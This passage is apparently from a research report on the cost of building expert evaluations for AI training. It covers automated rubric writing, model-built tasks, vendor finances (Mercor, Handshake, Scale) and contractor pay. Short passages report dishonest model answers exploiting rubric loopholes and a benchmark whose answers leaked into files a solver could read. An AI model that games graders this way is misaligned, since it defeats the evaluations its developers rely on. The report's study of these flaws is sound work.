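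Tkachenko and colleagues used the finished rubrics to rank answers from eight models and compared the rankings with those from expert rubrics. The average rank correlation over four benchmarks was 0.428, against 0.393 for the best earlier method. It was highest in law and finance, at 0.516, where the rubric writer had also seen experts' step-by-step reasoning. The rankings match only loosely, but two experts' rubrics wouldn't rank the answers identically either. Without knowing how closely experts match each other, it is hard to say how far the machine-written rubrics fall short.

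The method also relies on the stronger model being right. If both models miss that a side letter has changed the lease's notice period, comparing their answers won't reveal that the rubric should mention it. Tkachenko and colleagues advise developers always to have experts review the results, and say this is still far quicker than writing rubrics from scratch. Handshake has an interest in both the expert review and the time saved, because it sells experts' work and pays for their time.

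Reviewers also have to look for loopholes, and RubricArmor automates part of that. Its repaired rubrics were about three percentage points more accurate than the best rival method's at picking the better answer, and training with them gave the best results in 13 of 15 comparisons on three small models. Accuracy fell by more than five points when the attacking model only described possible faults instead of writing out a bad answer in full, probably because some of the repairs then fixed problems that didn't exist. Yang and colleagues compare RubricArmor with other automatic methods, not with experts.

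Their results also varied widely with the model that wrote the rubric. They tested several writers with the same judge on JudgeBench, a set of questions about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. Before any repairs, the judge picked the better answer 62.1% of the time with rubrics by Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 85.4% of the time with rubrics by GLM-5.1. Repairs then added 11.5 points for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite but only 0.9 for GLM-5.1. A strong model can presumably work out the right answer and put it in the rubric as a reference answer. Experts are needed much less where models can do that.

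In finance, *FinAutoRubric* (2026) reports a similar contrast. Its machine-written rubrics contained the expert's criterion along with the expected value, such as the right revenue figure, for 80.8% of criteria on one benchmark, 60.8% on another and 40.7% on a third, FrontierFinance. The experts who wrote the FrontierFinance rubrics had listed many facts not requested in the question. A professional might know to include some of these, but requiring others may be unfair to the model answering.

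A developer can also spread a small amount of expert time over many tasks. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, a study from the investment company Vanguard, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to rewrite questions so that a search engine would find the right passage. Experts graded about 100 rewritten questions and explained their grades. The researchers condensed the explanations into a rubric with four criteria, then used it alongside an automatic measure of search results to train the model on 79,000 questions.

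When the model was trained on both the automatic measure and the experts' rubric, the search engine put a correct passage among its top three results for 74.0% of test questions. The figure was 71.9% with no rewriting and 68.0% when the model was trained on a simple hit-or-miss reward. Training on the automatic measure without the rubric also gave 71.9%, so the rubric added about two points.

One rubric was enough here because all the tasks were of the same kind. In Gunjal and colleagues' study, where the medical questions varied widely, a single generic rubric did worse than specific ones. Vanguard's researchers also used a public set of general-knowledge questions rather than financial documents, so the experts made little use of their knowledge of finance.

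### When a model builds the whole task

A model that writes both a task and its rubric can easily produce a task that is impossible to complete. In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026), only 48.6% of the tasks in unverified, model-written web environments could be completed. Simple automatic rules caught structural faults but missed broken steps in the middle of a workflow, and a single check by a model also missed many faults. A developer who trained on the unverified set would use about half of its computing power on impossible tasks. Models learned better from thoroughly verified tasks, because a failed attempt then usually meant that the model had made a mistake.

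One remedy is to write the solution before the task. If a model invents the task first, a person or another model must then determine the right outcome. *AutoGym* (2026) starts from a blueprint of the solution and builds the task around it. For the lease, the program would fix the correct notice date and the contents of the side letter, and then a model would write a lease and emails to match. Adding irrelevant documents or extra steps makes the task harder without changing the answer.

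*SPADE* (2026) goes further by training the model that writes environments alongside the model that learns in them. As the learner improves, the writer produces harder environments that the learner can only just solve. Both methods can supply many solvable tasks, but a developer can't use either to find out whether a property lawyer would ever face such problems.

Models also struggle to write rubrics for questions that have no good answer. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) contains 169 tasks that nobody can complete properly from the evidence supplied, each with a certificate stating which claims the evidence allows. On the 45 hardest cases, dishonest answers exploited at least 36% of the rubrics from every generator tested, but none of the rubrics that followed the certificate. The exact rates are unreliable, because three versions of the final check gave 33.3%, 75.6% and 66.7% on the same rubrics,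 answers and scores. But the failure resembles the savings example, in which a machine rubric rewarded a made-up interest rate.

*Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, had a more capable model, Muse Spark 1.1, build benchmarks for AI research assistants. Each benchmark had ten tasks, complete with environment, grader and reference solution. The model revised its work over ten rounds, using its own attempts at the tasks, those of a weaker model called Muse Glimmer, and a model judge's criticisms. The researchers then gave the best version to Claude Opus 5, which had played no part in building it.

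Claude Opus 5 scored 98.0 out of 100 on the benchmark that Muse Spark built alone, so that benchmark was useless for telling strong models apart. When a person gave a one-sentence instruction for a benchmark about whether scientists' replies resolve peer reviewers' objections, the score fell to 83.1. With detailed instructions and a chosen list of sources, it fell to 65.9. On a benchmark about avoiding research ideas that had already failed, the scores were 90.7 with the one-sentence instruction and 84.4 with the detailed instructions and sources.

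A researcher's advice partway through also helped. When a benchmark about faulty training code stopped getting harder, the researcher told the model to use complete files instead of excerpts, set tasks that take several hours, and grade by running the repaired code. Muse Spark itself scored 64.2 on the final version, compared with 88.1 on a version developed further without this advice.

The evidence is limited in places. Muse Spark had only one unaided run, in which it also chose its own topic, and it both built the benchmarks and judged their quality. A lower score shows that a benchmark is harder, which doesn't make it more useful. The people directing the model were AI researchers designing tests of AI research, so they were experts in the subject.

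However, the judge did find real faults. In one case the answers had leaked into files that the solver could read, and in another a cited book chapter was actually a copy of a university home page. Li and colleagues conclude that models can run the whole process, but that nobody yet knows how to delegate the judgement of which problems are worth setting. They expect this to change as models improve.

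### Using work that people have already done

The sources that the Meta researchers chose were themselves records of expert work. In a published peer review, a reviewer objects to a claim, the authors reply, and the reviewer often says whether the reply is satisfactory. A benchmark builder can use that final expert judgement without paying someone to make a new one. Records like these could replace contractors in several ways, each with its own costs and legal limits.

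A company such as Salesforce or Slack knows its own software and the difficult cases that users run into. Barber and Denain list Anthropic's partnership with Benchling in biology and OpenAI's partnerships with Shopify and Stripe in shopping. Barber and Denain don't know the terms, but they think the product companies probably help create environments or tasks. A partner's help could save an AI developer much of the roughly $300,000 that a good copy of Slack costs.

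Barber and Denain also cite Cursor, a coding tool whose maker could build training tasks from its users' data. A programmer who keeps a suggested change has graded it for free, though people also keep bad code. Such data costs little to collect once a product has many users, but the maker's privacy terms and contracts with business customers limit what it may use. An AI developer that hasn't partnered with a product's owner may also meet resistance from that owner. Amazon blocked most AI agents from its site and sued Perplexity over a tool that shops there, although that dispute is about using the real site rather than training on a copy.

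*FinProBench* (2026) starts from real documents that finance professionals produced at work. A program extracts the skills behind them and writes a general rubric for each role, then adapts it to individual tasks. Each task takes 60–70% of its criteria from the general rubric. *FinProBench* estimates that this cuts the time to build a task from about four hours to 35 minutes. The rubrics have 38 to 49 criteria, which were not all split into single facts because that would have produced more than 1,000. The method assumes that the original documents were good, so someone still has to choose them well.

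Confidentiality is the main obstacle to using recorded work. Wired reported in January 2026 that OpenAI and Handshake AI were asking contractors to upload real files from past and current jobs, and to remove confidential and personal information first. A lawyer warned that this puts a developer at great risk, because it has to trust contractors to recognise what is confidential. The files may also belong to a former employer. A lawyer's duty to keep a client's secrets continues after the job ends. Under the simplest method in US health privacy rules, a hospital must remove 18 kinds of identifier before it can treat a patient's record as anonymous.

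Recordings of employees at work could capture steps that a finished document does not show, such as which file a banker opened first. Much less public evidence exists about such recordings than about documents. The best-known public record of office life is probably still the Enron email collection, about half a million messages from around 150 employees. The US energy regulator published it in 2003 after investigating the company, and researchers can download it for free.

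The employees hadn't agreed to this, and the collection's keepers later removed some messages when people complained. An employer that recorded its staff today would face stricter rules in Europe, where it would need a legal basis other than consent because data protection authorities doubt that workers can freely refuse their employer's request. Sorting the recordings would also cost money, since most would show routine work. And a recording of somebody drafting a memo doesn't show whether the memo was any good.

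**Outcomes measured in the world.** Li and colleagues' benchmark about failed ideas draws on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry of medical studies. If a trial's results didn't support its hypothesis, an assistant loses marks for proposing the same idea. The trials were expensive, but the registry is free to use. It has few legal limits on its use because it publishes summary results rather than patients' records.

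Software has a similar advantage because projects such as PyTorch keep public records of mistakes and how people fixed them. Few professions have records this complete. Li and colleagues took faulty code from these records and graded a repair by whether it restored the program's performance.

Elsewhere, outcomes are slower and harder to interpret. A trial can take years, and a sensible idea can still fail. Whether the shopkeeper gets out of the lease depends on the landlord's mood as well as the memo's quality. An old result may also be in a model's pretraining data, in which case the model can get the answer right without any judgement.

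### What is left for the expert

The substitutes remove different parts of the job:

| Substitute | Drafting | Checking | Deciding what counts as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model writes a rubric from a reference answer | Mostly removed | Remains | An expert did this when writing the answer |
| Model copies the approach of similar rubrics | Mostly removed | Remains | Earlier experts did this |
| Models look for loopholes and gaps | Partly removed | Partly removed | Mostly remains |
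| One rubric from about 100 graded examples | Removed for each new task | Needed once | Needed once |
| Model builds the whole task | Mostly removed | Partly removed | Remains |
| Product software and usage data | Partly removed | Partly removed | Users' choices give a rough guide |
| Documents from past jobs | Mostly removed | Remains | Somebody must choose good documents |
| Recordings of work | Partly removed | Remains | Remains |
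| Measured outcomes | Remains | Mostly removed | Somebody must choose the outcome |

Drafting is the easiest part of the expert's work to replace, and models already do much of it. Experts still have to correct the drafts, as they did at length for PPT-Eval. Deciding what counts as good is the hardest part to replace, except where a model can work out the right answer itself. In several cases an expert still makes that decision, but does so earlier, or once for many tasks.

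Cheaper drafting also saves less than it seems to. If an expert costs $100 an hour and automation cuts the time per task from four hours to 35 minutes, as in FinProBench, it saves about $340 per task. That is 10% of the total for a task that costs $1,000 to buy and $2,400 in computing power to train on. If automation also lowered the share of sound tasks from 90% to below 81%, each sound task would cost more than before. If computing power cost $480 per task instead, the share could fall to about 69% before that happened.

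## Who sells expert evaluations, and who keeps the money?

Mercor pays contractors about 67 cents of every dollar it receives from AI developers. The other 33 cents covers recruiting, checking, computing power, salaries and any profit. Handshake, a rival vendor, keeps about 30 cents. Both companies are private, so these figures come from journalists' documents and sources, and from what the companies tell investors.

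### The sellers

Scale AI and Surge AI grew by selling ratings. *Feeding the machine* recounts that Scale supplied many of the human judgements behind chatbots after ChatGPT came out. Surge, which the data scientist Edwin Chen funded without outside investors, grew more quietly. Its 2024 revenue was about $1.2 billion, according to Forbes figures cited in 虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), and Chen says it was profitable almost from the first day.

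In June 2025 Meta bought 49% of Scale for $14.3 billion and hired its founder, Alexandr Wang. Other developers then had to consider whether a rival could learn what they were training their models to do. *The Human Data Supply Chain Behind Frontier AI* cites a Reuters report that Google planned to leave Scale, and concludes that neutrality has become part of what a vendor sells. SiliconANGLE (2025) suggests that some of the business Scale lost went to Mercor, whose annualised revenue (monthly revenue times twelve) rose from $100 million in March 2025 to over $450 million in September.

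The newer vendors already had a supply of people. Handshake ran a jobs site for students, and Turing placed software engineers. Mercor began in 2023 by matching Indian engineers with American start-ups. *揭秘Mercor* (周, 2026) reports that its first customer paid $500 a week, of which Mercor passed on about 70%. Later it recruited more than a thousand engineers for AI developers through Scale. When some of the engineers complained about how Scale paid and managed them, Mercor started selling directly to the developers.

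Smaller firms, such as Mechanize, specialise in environments. In July 2026 Mercor bought one of them, Deeptune, which had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications for AI agents to practise on. Dina (2026), in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, points out a possible conflict of interest, because Foody had personally invested in Deeptune.

Sama, whose Nairobi staff labelled violent text for OpenAI, is closing. In *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*, Perrigo (2026) reports seeing a letter telling creditors that the company was selling off its assets.

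### Where a dollar paid to Mercor goes

Mercor had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, with 91% coming from makers of foundation models, according to Weinberg and Hornstein's report for The Information, the best source on the company's finances. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, a Chinese summary of that report by 茄子 (2026), gives the margins. Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to contractors. Its gross margin, the share left after the direct costs of the work, was about 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026. The summary mistakenly measures the 70% rise in revenue against the same period a year earlier instead of the whole of 2025.

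Two thirds of $614 million is about $409 million, or just under $16 million a week. That fits Mercor's statement in May, which 周 quotes, that it was paying contractors more than $14 million a week.

"Gross" revenue counts everything customers pay, including the part passed on to contractors. Mercor told TechCrunch that audit firms recommend this method and that Surge and Scale use it too (*AI training startup Mercor eyes $10B+ valuation on $450 million run rate*). It still makes a vendor look much too large when its revenue is compared with a software company's. Foody said Mercor's annualised revenue passed $2 billion in June 2026. That figure, probably the $2 billion Depue had heard about, projects one strong month's revenue over a year. About $660 million of it would remain after contractors were paid.

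In November Mercor raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, twice its October 2025 valuation. The new valuation is 10 times the June figure before contractors' pay and 30 times the figure after it. Riley (2026) notes in *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* that part of the money bought shares from employees, and that Mercor hasn't disclosed how much was left for the business.

Less is public about how Mercor spends its 33 cents. Foody (2026) wrote in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, which announced the round, that the company spends three times as much on inference (running AI models) as on employees' salaries. If the whole 33 cents went to those two things, about 25 cents would go to inference and 8 to salaries. Both are upper limits unless Mercor is losing money, because it also pays for offices in three cities and for research.

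### Why contractors get most of the money

An evaluation costs almost nothing to copy, so a vendor that sold each one many times would pay out only a small part of its revenue. If Mercor pays experts $670 to make a task and sells it to one developer for $1,000, the experts get 67% of the revenue. If it sells the task to four developers at that price, they get about 17%. A payout of two thirds means that Mercor's revenue across all its buyers is only about one and a half times what it pays experts, which for now makes it closer to a staffing agency than to a software company.

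Mercor's vice-president Chirag Mahapatra says in *AI 数据公司凶猛* that the company sells some datasets to a single developer and others to several, which spreads the cost of experts' time, software and reviews. An exclusive deal brings in more per sale, but the vendor can't sell that dataset to anyone else. Selling to the same customer again is harder than selling to several customers, because a developer that buys 100,000 items can reword them into 300,000. The vendor's next batch therefore has to cover something else, such as another branch of law.

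Mercor forecasts a gross margin of 46% next year and 56% in 2030. At 56%, it would take in about $2.27 for every dollar of direct costs, up from about $1.50 now. It could raise its margin by selling more copies of its evaluations, renting out environments, having models do more of the drafting, or paying contractors less for the same work.

Handshake divides its revenue in much the same way. According to The Information, its AI training business was taking in almost $1 billion a year before paying its experts, up from an annual rate of $550 million in January and no more than $10 million twelve months before the report. 虎嗅网's *一家校园招聘平台，一年多出10亿美元的AI训练生意* (2026) dates the $1 billion figure to April and adds that Handshake kept about $300 million after paying its experts, so the experts got about 70 cents of each dollar. The research firm Sacra estimates that Handshake kept $300 million out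 of $950 million, which puts the experts' share at 68 cents.

Handshake's chief executive, Garrett Lord, says that 89% of the experts on its AI projects in a recent month were already in its network of 30 million people. Competitors have to advertise on TikTok and Instagram to find experts such as accountants. Handshake's advantage wouldn't show up in the share of revenue paid to experts, though, because vendors pay for advertising out of the share they keep.

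### What a vendor adds

For one project, Mercor advertised for a lawyer with an advanced degree, native Mandarin and at least two years of practice in China. Applicants sent a CV, had two interviews with an AI system and then did a paid trial. A developer could run this search itself, but it would have to run another the next month for, say, petroleum engineers, and might no longer need lawyers by then.

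Once recruited, contractors on some of Mercor's projects use software called RL Studio, in which a writer creates a task and a reviewer approves it, sends it back or discards it. The work can be elaborate. For APEX-SWE, a coding test that Mercor built with the company Cognition, an engineer writes 500 to 1,000 lines of logs from a system running normally, hides 10 to 20 lines of symptoms among them, and then sets up the chat records, monitoring tools and reference repair.

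Vendors are also automating the checking. Handshake's grader, Gandalf, works inside the environment and selects which files to inspect. In Handshake's own tests, the cheapest version cost about $42 to run and had an F1 score of 0.633, compared with about $422 and 0.604 for the best competing method.

Mercor had a little over 200 employees early in 2026 and more than 30,000 contractors working each week in May, or about 150 contractors per employee. Software must do much of the supervision, and it doesn't always work. Forbes' *Mercor's 23-Year-Old Billionaire Founders Grapple With Employee Fraud And North Korean Infiltration* (2026) reports that an early employee embezzled company money, and its headline also mentions North Korean infiltration. AI developers that pay for vetted contractors still have reason to do some vetting themselves.

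### A few large buyers

Mercor told potential investors that its main customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, along with newer developers such as Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab. Losing one of the largest would hurt any vendor, so these customers can ask for thousands of people at short notice and stop just as quickly. Contractors told Forbes that a project on Meta's short videos, with more than 5,000 people in its chat group, ended abruptly in November 2025. Mercor called the coverage inaccurate, and Foody later said the company had told recruits the project was temporary.

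周 thinks vendors have the power, arguing that as leading models become more alike, the developer with exclusive access to the best data wins each round, so a firm like Mercor can dictate terms to OpenAI and Anthropic. By contrast, Palazzolo writes in *The Data Labeling Company Serving Chinese Model Builders* that data companies matter but aren't absolutely crucial, and that their customers have cut spending from time to time.

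Mercor's margins fit somewhere between the two. A vendor with no bargaining power would have trouble raising its margin from 27% to 33% while growing this fast. But 33% is low for a company that supposedly decides who wins. Developers can also buy from Surge, Handshake, Turing and Scale, and much of what they buy is the time of experts who can sign up with several vendors.

Nvidia is an important customer of Mercor and, since November, an investor. If Nvidia's data purchases raise Mercor's valuation, Nvidia shares in the gain. The purchases are still real, but this is a reason to be careful about treating the valuation as independent.

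### Doing the work in-house

A set of tasks reveals which skills a developer is trying to improve and how it defines good work. Mercor acknowledges that such data has become core intellectual property for AI developers, and that they have sound reasons to make it themselves. It now offers to recruit and manage experts who work on the customer's own platform, where the customer controls the data and can deal with the experts directly. This keeps Mercor in business, but in the part of the job that other recruiters could most easily take over.

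Chinese developers have also reorganised around data. *AI 数据公司凶猛* reports that ByteDance has merged several purchasing and quality-checking teams into one top-level department, and that Tencent has put its AI data department under Shunyu Yao, whose essay *The Second Half* argued for better evaluation. Insiders at DeepSeek say that nine tenths of its researchers work on data. Teams can label examples while they wait to use the chips.

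Meta tried using its own staff as a source of AI training data. TechSpot's *Meta hits pause on AI training project* (2026) describes a programme that began in April 2026 and collected detailed records of employees' activity at work. Meta paused it in June after some of the data became visible across the company.

Developers still buy from outside because no internal team covers every profession, and sometimes for less respectable reasons. A purchasing manager told Z Finance, for *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), that big Chinese companies approve large data budgets early in the year and then have to spend them. The manager also said outside vendors act as a buffer when the material raises copyright or privacy problems. Another insider said that at some companies, published papers and new model designs count for more towards promotion than cleaning data, so ambitious employees don't want to lead that work.

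### Selling to ordinary companies

Selling to ordinary companies would make vendors less dependent on a handful of customers who might learn to do without them. Mercor's fundraising documents already list the financial firms Ramp, Blue Owl and Citi as customers. The company expects that by 2028 it will earn more from start-ups and large businesses combined than from foundation-model makers.

Foody tells these companies that a model may have learned how accountants close the books but not how a particular company does it. Mercor offers to turn the company's own procedures into an evaluation, compare models on it, and train a freely available model to do better. Jai Das of Sapphire Ventures, an investor in the November round, expects demand to shift toward this kind of work as open models get good enough for businesses to build on.

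Expert evaluations are probably easier to sell for measuring models than for training them. A company could buy 100 tasks at $1,000 each and test several models on them for $100,000, plus the cost of running the models. Training is harder to justify for one customer. In the banking example, 1,000 tasks paid for themselves only after about 85,000 analyses, far more than most banks would ever do.

Mercor's forecasts depend on a great many companies buying anyway. In the documents, Mercor projects gross revenue of nearly $69 billion in 2030, according to 周, with 57% of it from the Fortune 2000, a list of large companies. That is about $39 billion, or an average of nearly $20 million a year from each company. To reach $69 billion from the $2.8 billion annualised rate that Mercor expects at the end of 2026, revenue would have to more than double every year for four years. A company preparing to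 raise money has good reason to be optimistic, so the forecast is weak evidence of what businesses will pay.

Ordinary companies can also supply data. Constantin (2026) reports in *micro1 commits $1bn to company data for AI agents, financed by Citi* that the vendor micro1 plans to spend $1 billion on companies' data in 12 months, with finance from Citi and the lender Hercules. In China, the vendor Humanlaya looks for bankrupt companies that had about 100 staff at their peak and buys their emails, chats and business records as material for simulated workplaces.

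### When many developers share one supplier

In March 2026 attackers got into Mercor's systems through LiteLLM, an open-source tool that many AI developers use. They may have taken up to four terabytes, including internal data and contractors' personal details. Contractors filed class actions, and Meta suspended its work with Mercor.

The suspension was still in force in July, according to 茄子, and Dina said that month that Mercor had lost its Meta work because of the breach. In November, *AI 数据公司凶猛* still listed the suspension among the consequences. Mercor's other main customers seem to have stayed, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were still on its customer list in July, and revenue grew quickly despite the loss of Meta's work.

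A breach at a shared vendor could expose several developers' plans at once. Kannegieter argues in *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* that specialised data is one of the few advantages leading American developers still have, and that hacks like this one could erase it. If the stolen files included finished tasks and rubrics, a competitor could train on them without paying any experts. The tasks would also become less reliable as tests.

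Using several vendors limits the damage from any one breach, but the vendors may all rely on the same software. Attackers compromised LiteLLM again in October. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports that people downloaded the malicious version about 49,000 times in the roughly two hours it was available.

A shared supplier can also pass on an advantage without theft, by using what it learns from one customer to serve another. Куликова's *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor* reports that the founders of micro1 and Scale AI have publicly attacked Mercor for selling training data to Chinese developers. Foody confirmed that Mercor has Chinese customers but said they bring in less than 1% of revenue, and he denied helping them copy OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The critics have an interest in damaging a competitor. Still,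 Mercor is seeking more of this business, and The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that it plans to open an office in Asia next year.

### The Chinese market

Much of the public information about Chinese vendors comes from trade reports that rely on unnamed insiders, so it is less certain than Mercor's revenue. The most prominent newcomer is UniPat, which is less than a year old. In September 2026 it was reportedly in talks to raise about $300 million at a $2.5 billion valuation, with Alibaba leading the round and Tencent taking part. Its founder, Li Kuan, worked on Alibaba's Qwen models. UniPat has published ExpertEval, a set of 3,213 cases in medicine, finance and law with about 22 criteria each. It has also published a test of 106 tasks across 23 business applications.

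Sellers reportedly ask 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (roughly $150 to $440) for one record of a user's actions, and about 10,000 yuan (roughly $1,500) for a complete work scenario. These prices are close to the $200 to $2,000 per task that Barber and Denain's interviewees quoted.

Estimates of the market's size conflict. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) repeats Forbes' estimate that six large Chinese developers spend about $500 million a year with American data companies. The newsletter Roko's Basilisk traces that figure to two data entrepreneurs, who based it on estimates by executives at Tencent and ByteDance. Z Finance puts total Chinese spending on advanced data at no more than about 2 billion yuan ($300 million) a year. The two estimates may cover different kinds of data, but if Z Finance is right, UniPat's proposed valuation is more than eight times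 what all its potential Chinese customers spend on advanced data in a year.

Z Finance also follows one order through its subcontractors, citing an earlier report by the technology outlet Silicon Star. A Beijing developer ordered 100,000 questions and answers in law, medicine and programming at 50 yuan each. The main contractor passed the work to regional firms at 30 yuan, and they passed it to campus agents at 12 to 15. The students who did the work got 1.5 to 3 yuan.

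| | Share that reached the people doing the work | Share that intermediaries kept |
|---|---|---|
| Mercor, second quarter of 2026 | about 67% | about 33% |
| Handshake's AI business, April 2026 | about 70% | about 30% |
| The Chinese order | 3–6% | 94–97% |

This order shows how a developer can pay a reasonable price and still get work from people with no relevant training. But one order can't represent a whole market, and Z Finance presents it as an example of how bad things get.

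The buyer in such a case usually checks only 3% to 5% of the items. Z Finance describes contractors who prepare the first 5% with great care and fill in the rest with scripts. This works only if the buyer checks the front of the batch. A buyer who picked 20 items at random from such a batch would almost certainly find filler.

Buyers have started to test a vendor's data with ablations, in which they train a model with the data and again without it, then compare the results. If they find no improvement, or find the data messy, they may blacklist the vendor permanently. An ablation is a better test than reading samples because it measures what the buyer is paying for. But it can be unfair to a good vendor, since buyers often run it on very small models, and the same batch sometimes helps one developer's model and not another's.

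Z Finance describes vendors that publish a benchmark designed to make leading models fail, then sell the models' developers training material for it. Silicon Star has reported that some vendors promise shares to people who can influence what a developer buys.

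## What are experts paid, and what has happened to ordinary annotators?

Mercor's contractors receive about two thirds of what its customers pay, but individual earnings are much harder to establish. Vendors advertise hourly rates, while a contractor's income also depends on how many hours of work they get and how many of those hours the vendor pays for.

### Posted rates

The highest figures come from advertisements for particular jobs. PYMNTS describes offers of up to $400 an hour to civil rights lawyers, and Staton's Financial Times profile of Mercor gives rates of up to $375 for radiologists.

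Most listings for experts pay less. On Mercor's site, emergency physicians can get $100 to $200, management consultants $100, and software engineers with experience of AI agents $70 to $110. LinkedIn opened a rival marketplace in April 2026. Its rates range from $40 for linguists and safety testers to $150 for senior software engineers, according to TechCentral.ie's *LinkedIn launches AI job market to challenge the sector* (2026).

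The broadest count of advertisements comes from a job board. On 5 December 2026, AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* gave a median of $50 an hour across 3,262 advertised rates, with a typical range of $35 to $150. The board's rate card also compares platforms within each field:

| Field | Highest platform median | Lowest platform median | Ratio | Platforms compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
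| Medicine and nursing | $180 (Handshake AI) | $37 (Invisible) | 4.9 | 15 |
| Law | $141 (IXO) | $20 (RWS TrainAI) | 7.1 | 11 |
| Finance and accounting | $180 (Surge AI) | $18 (Volga Partners) | 10.0 | 17 |
| Software and IT | $110 (IXO) | $30 (Rise Data Labs) | 3.7 | 18 |

Typical pay in surveys is lower than the headline figures. HireArt, a staffing firm, found that entry-level generalists in the United States earn $12.50 to $15.50 an hour, according to Briefly's *AI model training needs are changing*. *Could you be an AI data trainer?* reports HireArt's estimate that subject experts can earn $125,000 a year. That is about $60 an hour for full-time, year-round work, which few contractors have. The same article cites an average of $64,984 a year for all AI data trainers from the recruitment site ZipRecruiter, or about $31 an hour on the same basis.

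HireArt's figures need some caution. The firm supplies contract workers, so it has an interest in what employers think they should pay. In *What We Learned from Our AI Compensation Survey*, HireArt reports just over 150 data points, drawn from workers, job advertisements and its own records. These cover more than 15 countries and 20 specialisms, which leaves very few for any one job in any one place.

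### Why the rates differ so much

Median US pay in 2024 was about $64 an hour for software developers, $80 for physicists and $73 for lawyers, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Recruiters offer software engineers up to $120 and condensed matter physicists up to $170, in both cases about twice the median for their professions. The $400 offered to civil rights lawyers is more than five times the median for lawyers, though it is close to what some lawyers bill their clients.

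What workers could earn elsewhere may also explain some of the low rates. An unemployed lawyer who takes a job at $20 an hour isn't giving up one that pays $73. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce that includes professionals who have lost their jobs, underemployed writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees who can't find work.

Licensing seems to matter less than what experts can earn elsewhere, although a licence does limit who can practise medicine or law and gives vendors a quick way to check that an applicant is qualified. The best-paying platform for finance, where many jobs need no licence, advertises the same $180 as the best-paying platform for medicine. Condensed matter physicists don't need a licence either. Radiologists do, but they also earn a great deal in hospitals, so either factor could explain their high rate.

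Rare skills command high pay only when there is demand for them. Very few people can interpret geophysical surveys of mineral deposits, yet Mercor offers them $80 to $90 an hour in a current listing, AITraining.jobs' *Geophysics Expert*, which is less than it will pay some software engineers. There are millions of software engineers, but AI developers want far more of their work. Common skills can also command high rates. English is the most frequently listed language on the job board, and median rates for work in it range from $12 to $160 across platforms, so the highest-paying buyers must be paying for something other than the language.

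Urgency may also raise pay, but this is hard to test. Sacra reports that Mercor sets pay separately for each project, which would let it offer more when a customer is in a hurry. A test would compare rates for the same work before and after a deadline tightened. Some jobs are certainly rushed. 凤凰网 describes a copywriter, called Katya in the article, who received an offer from Mercor on a Sunday evening. The project's induction meeting began 45 minutes after she signed. The work involved rating chatbot conversations, many of them with people practising English, which is the kind of work that usually pays least. Haste alone probably doesn't raise pay for generalist work to expert rates.

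Location appears to explain more of the pay gap between platforms than licensing or urgency does. AITraining.jobs found that, across all countries, the best-paying platform for law, medicine and finance advertised 25 times as much as the worst, compared with 12.5 times as much among roles open to US residents. In the typical kind of work, the best-paying platform still offered US residents 4.35 times as much as the worst. Some of the remaining gap must come from differences in the jobs, because "law" covers both writing a rubric for a complex lease and checking whether a contract contains a signature. Some may reflect applicants not knowing what other platforms pay.

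Field also helps to explain a pay gap between men and women. Deel, a company that hires and pays workers on behalf of other firms, found that male AI trainers in the United States earned a median of $50 an hour and female trainers $30. In *Teaching AI to think*, Deel's own account of the data, Cunningham (2026) attributes the gap to the kinds of work men and women do. Women held 55% of the psychologist roles but only 26% of the mathematician roles. This is a reasonable explanation, but Cunningham doesn't compare men and women within the same field, which would show how much of the gap is due to field.

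### From an hourly rate to a week's pay

Mercor advertises payouts of more than $4 million a day and an average contracted rate of $90 an hour. It usually says that 30,000 contractors are active each week. If $4 million a day is split among that many people, each gets about $133 a day, or $930 a week, which is just under ten hours of work at the average of $95 an hour that Staton reports.

Even ten hours a week may be an overestimate. Staton's average dates from a time when Mercor paid out about $2 million a day, also to around 30,000 people. Each contractor therefore received about $470 a week, enough to pay for five hours of work. Mercor's payouts have since doubled, but if the number of contractors has grown too, the typical week would still be closer to five hours than ten.

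Other reported averages make only a small difference. Sacra cites an earlier one of more than $85. EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* gives $110 for October 2026, and at that rate $930 buys about eight and a half hours. How Mercor calculates the average matters more. A "contracted" rate is the rate in the agreement. If Mercor averages over contracts, a surgeon who signs up for $200 an hour and never works counts as much as a generalist who works 40 hours a week at $20. If workers averaged $50 per paid hour, the same $930 would represent nearly 19 hours.

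The payouts are also averages across people. A radiologist who works ten hours at $375 an hour earns $3,750, about as much as four average contractors, so the median contractor probably earns less than the $930 average. Different people work in different weeks, so multiplying the weekly figure by 52 doesn't give a contractor's annual income.

A survey of a different vendor's workers found somewhat longer hours. For Oxford Economics' *The Economic Impact of the Data Annotation Industry* (2025), which Scale AI paid for, 914 American annotators on Scale's Outlier platform answered questions in October 2025. They usually spent this long on the work each week, including onboarding and research:

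| Hours a week | Share of annotators |
|---|---|
| Under 5 | 14% |
| 5–9 | 16% |
| 10–19 | 24% |
| 20–29 | 24% |
| 30–39 | 14% |
| 40 or more | 9% |

Oxford Economics invited a random selection of Outlier annotators to take its survey. This is better than an open online poll, but people who had given up on the platform were presumably less likely to reply. The median annotator worked between 10 and 19 hours a week. For many, annotation was a second income. Nearly a quarter had a full-time job, and three quarters of those spent fewer than 19 hours a week on annotation.

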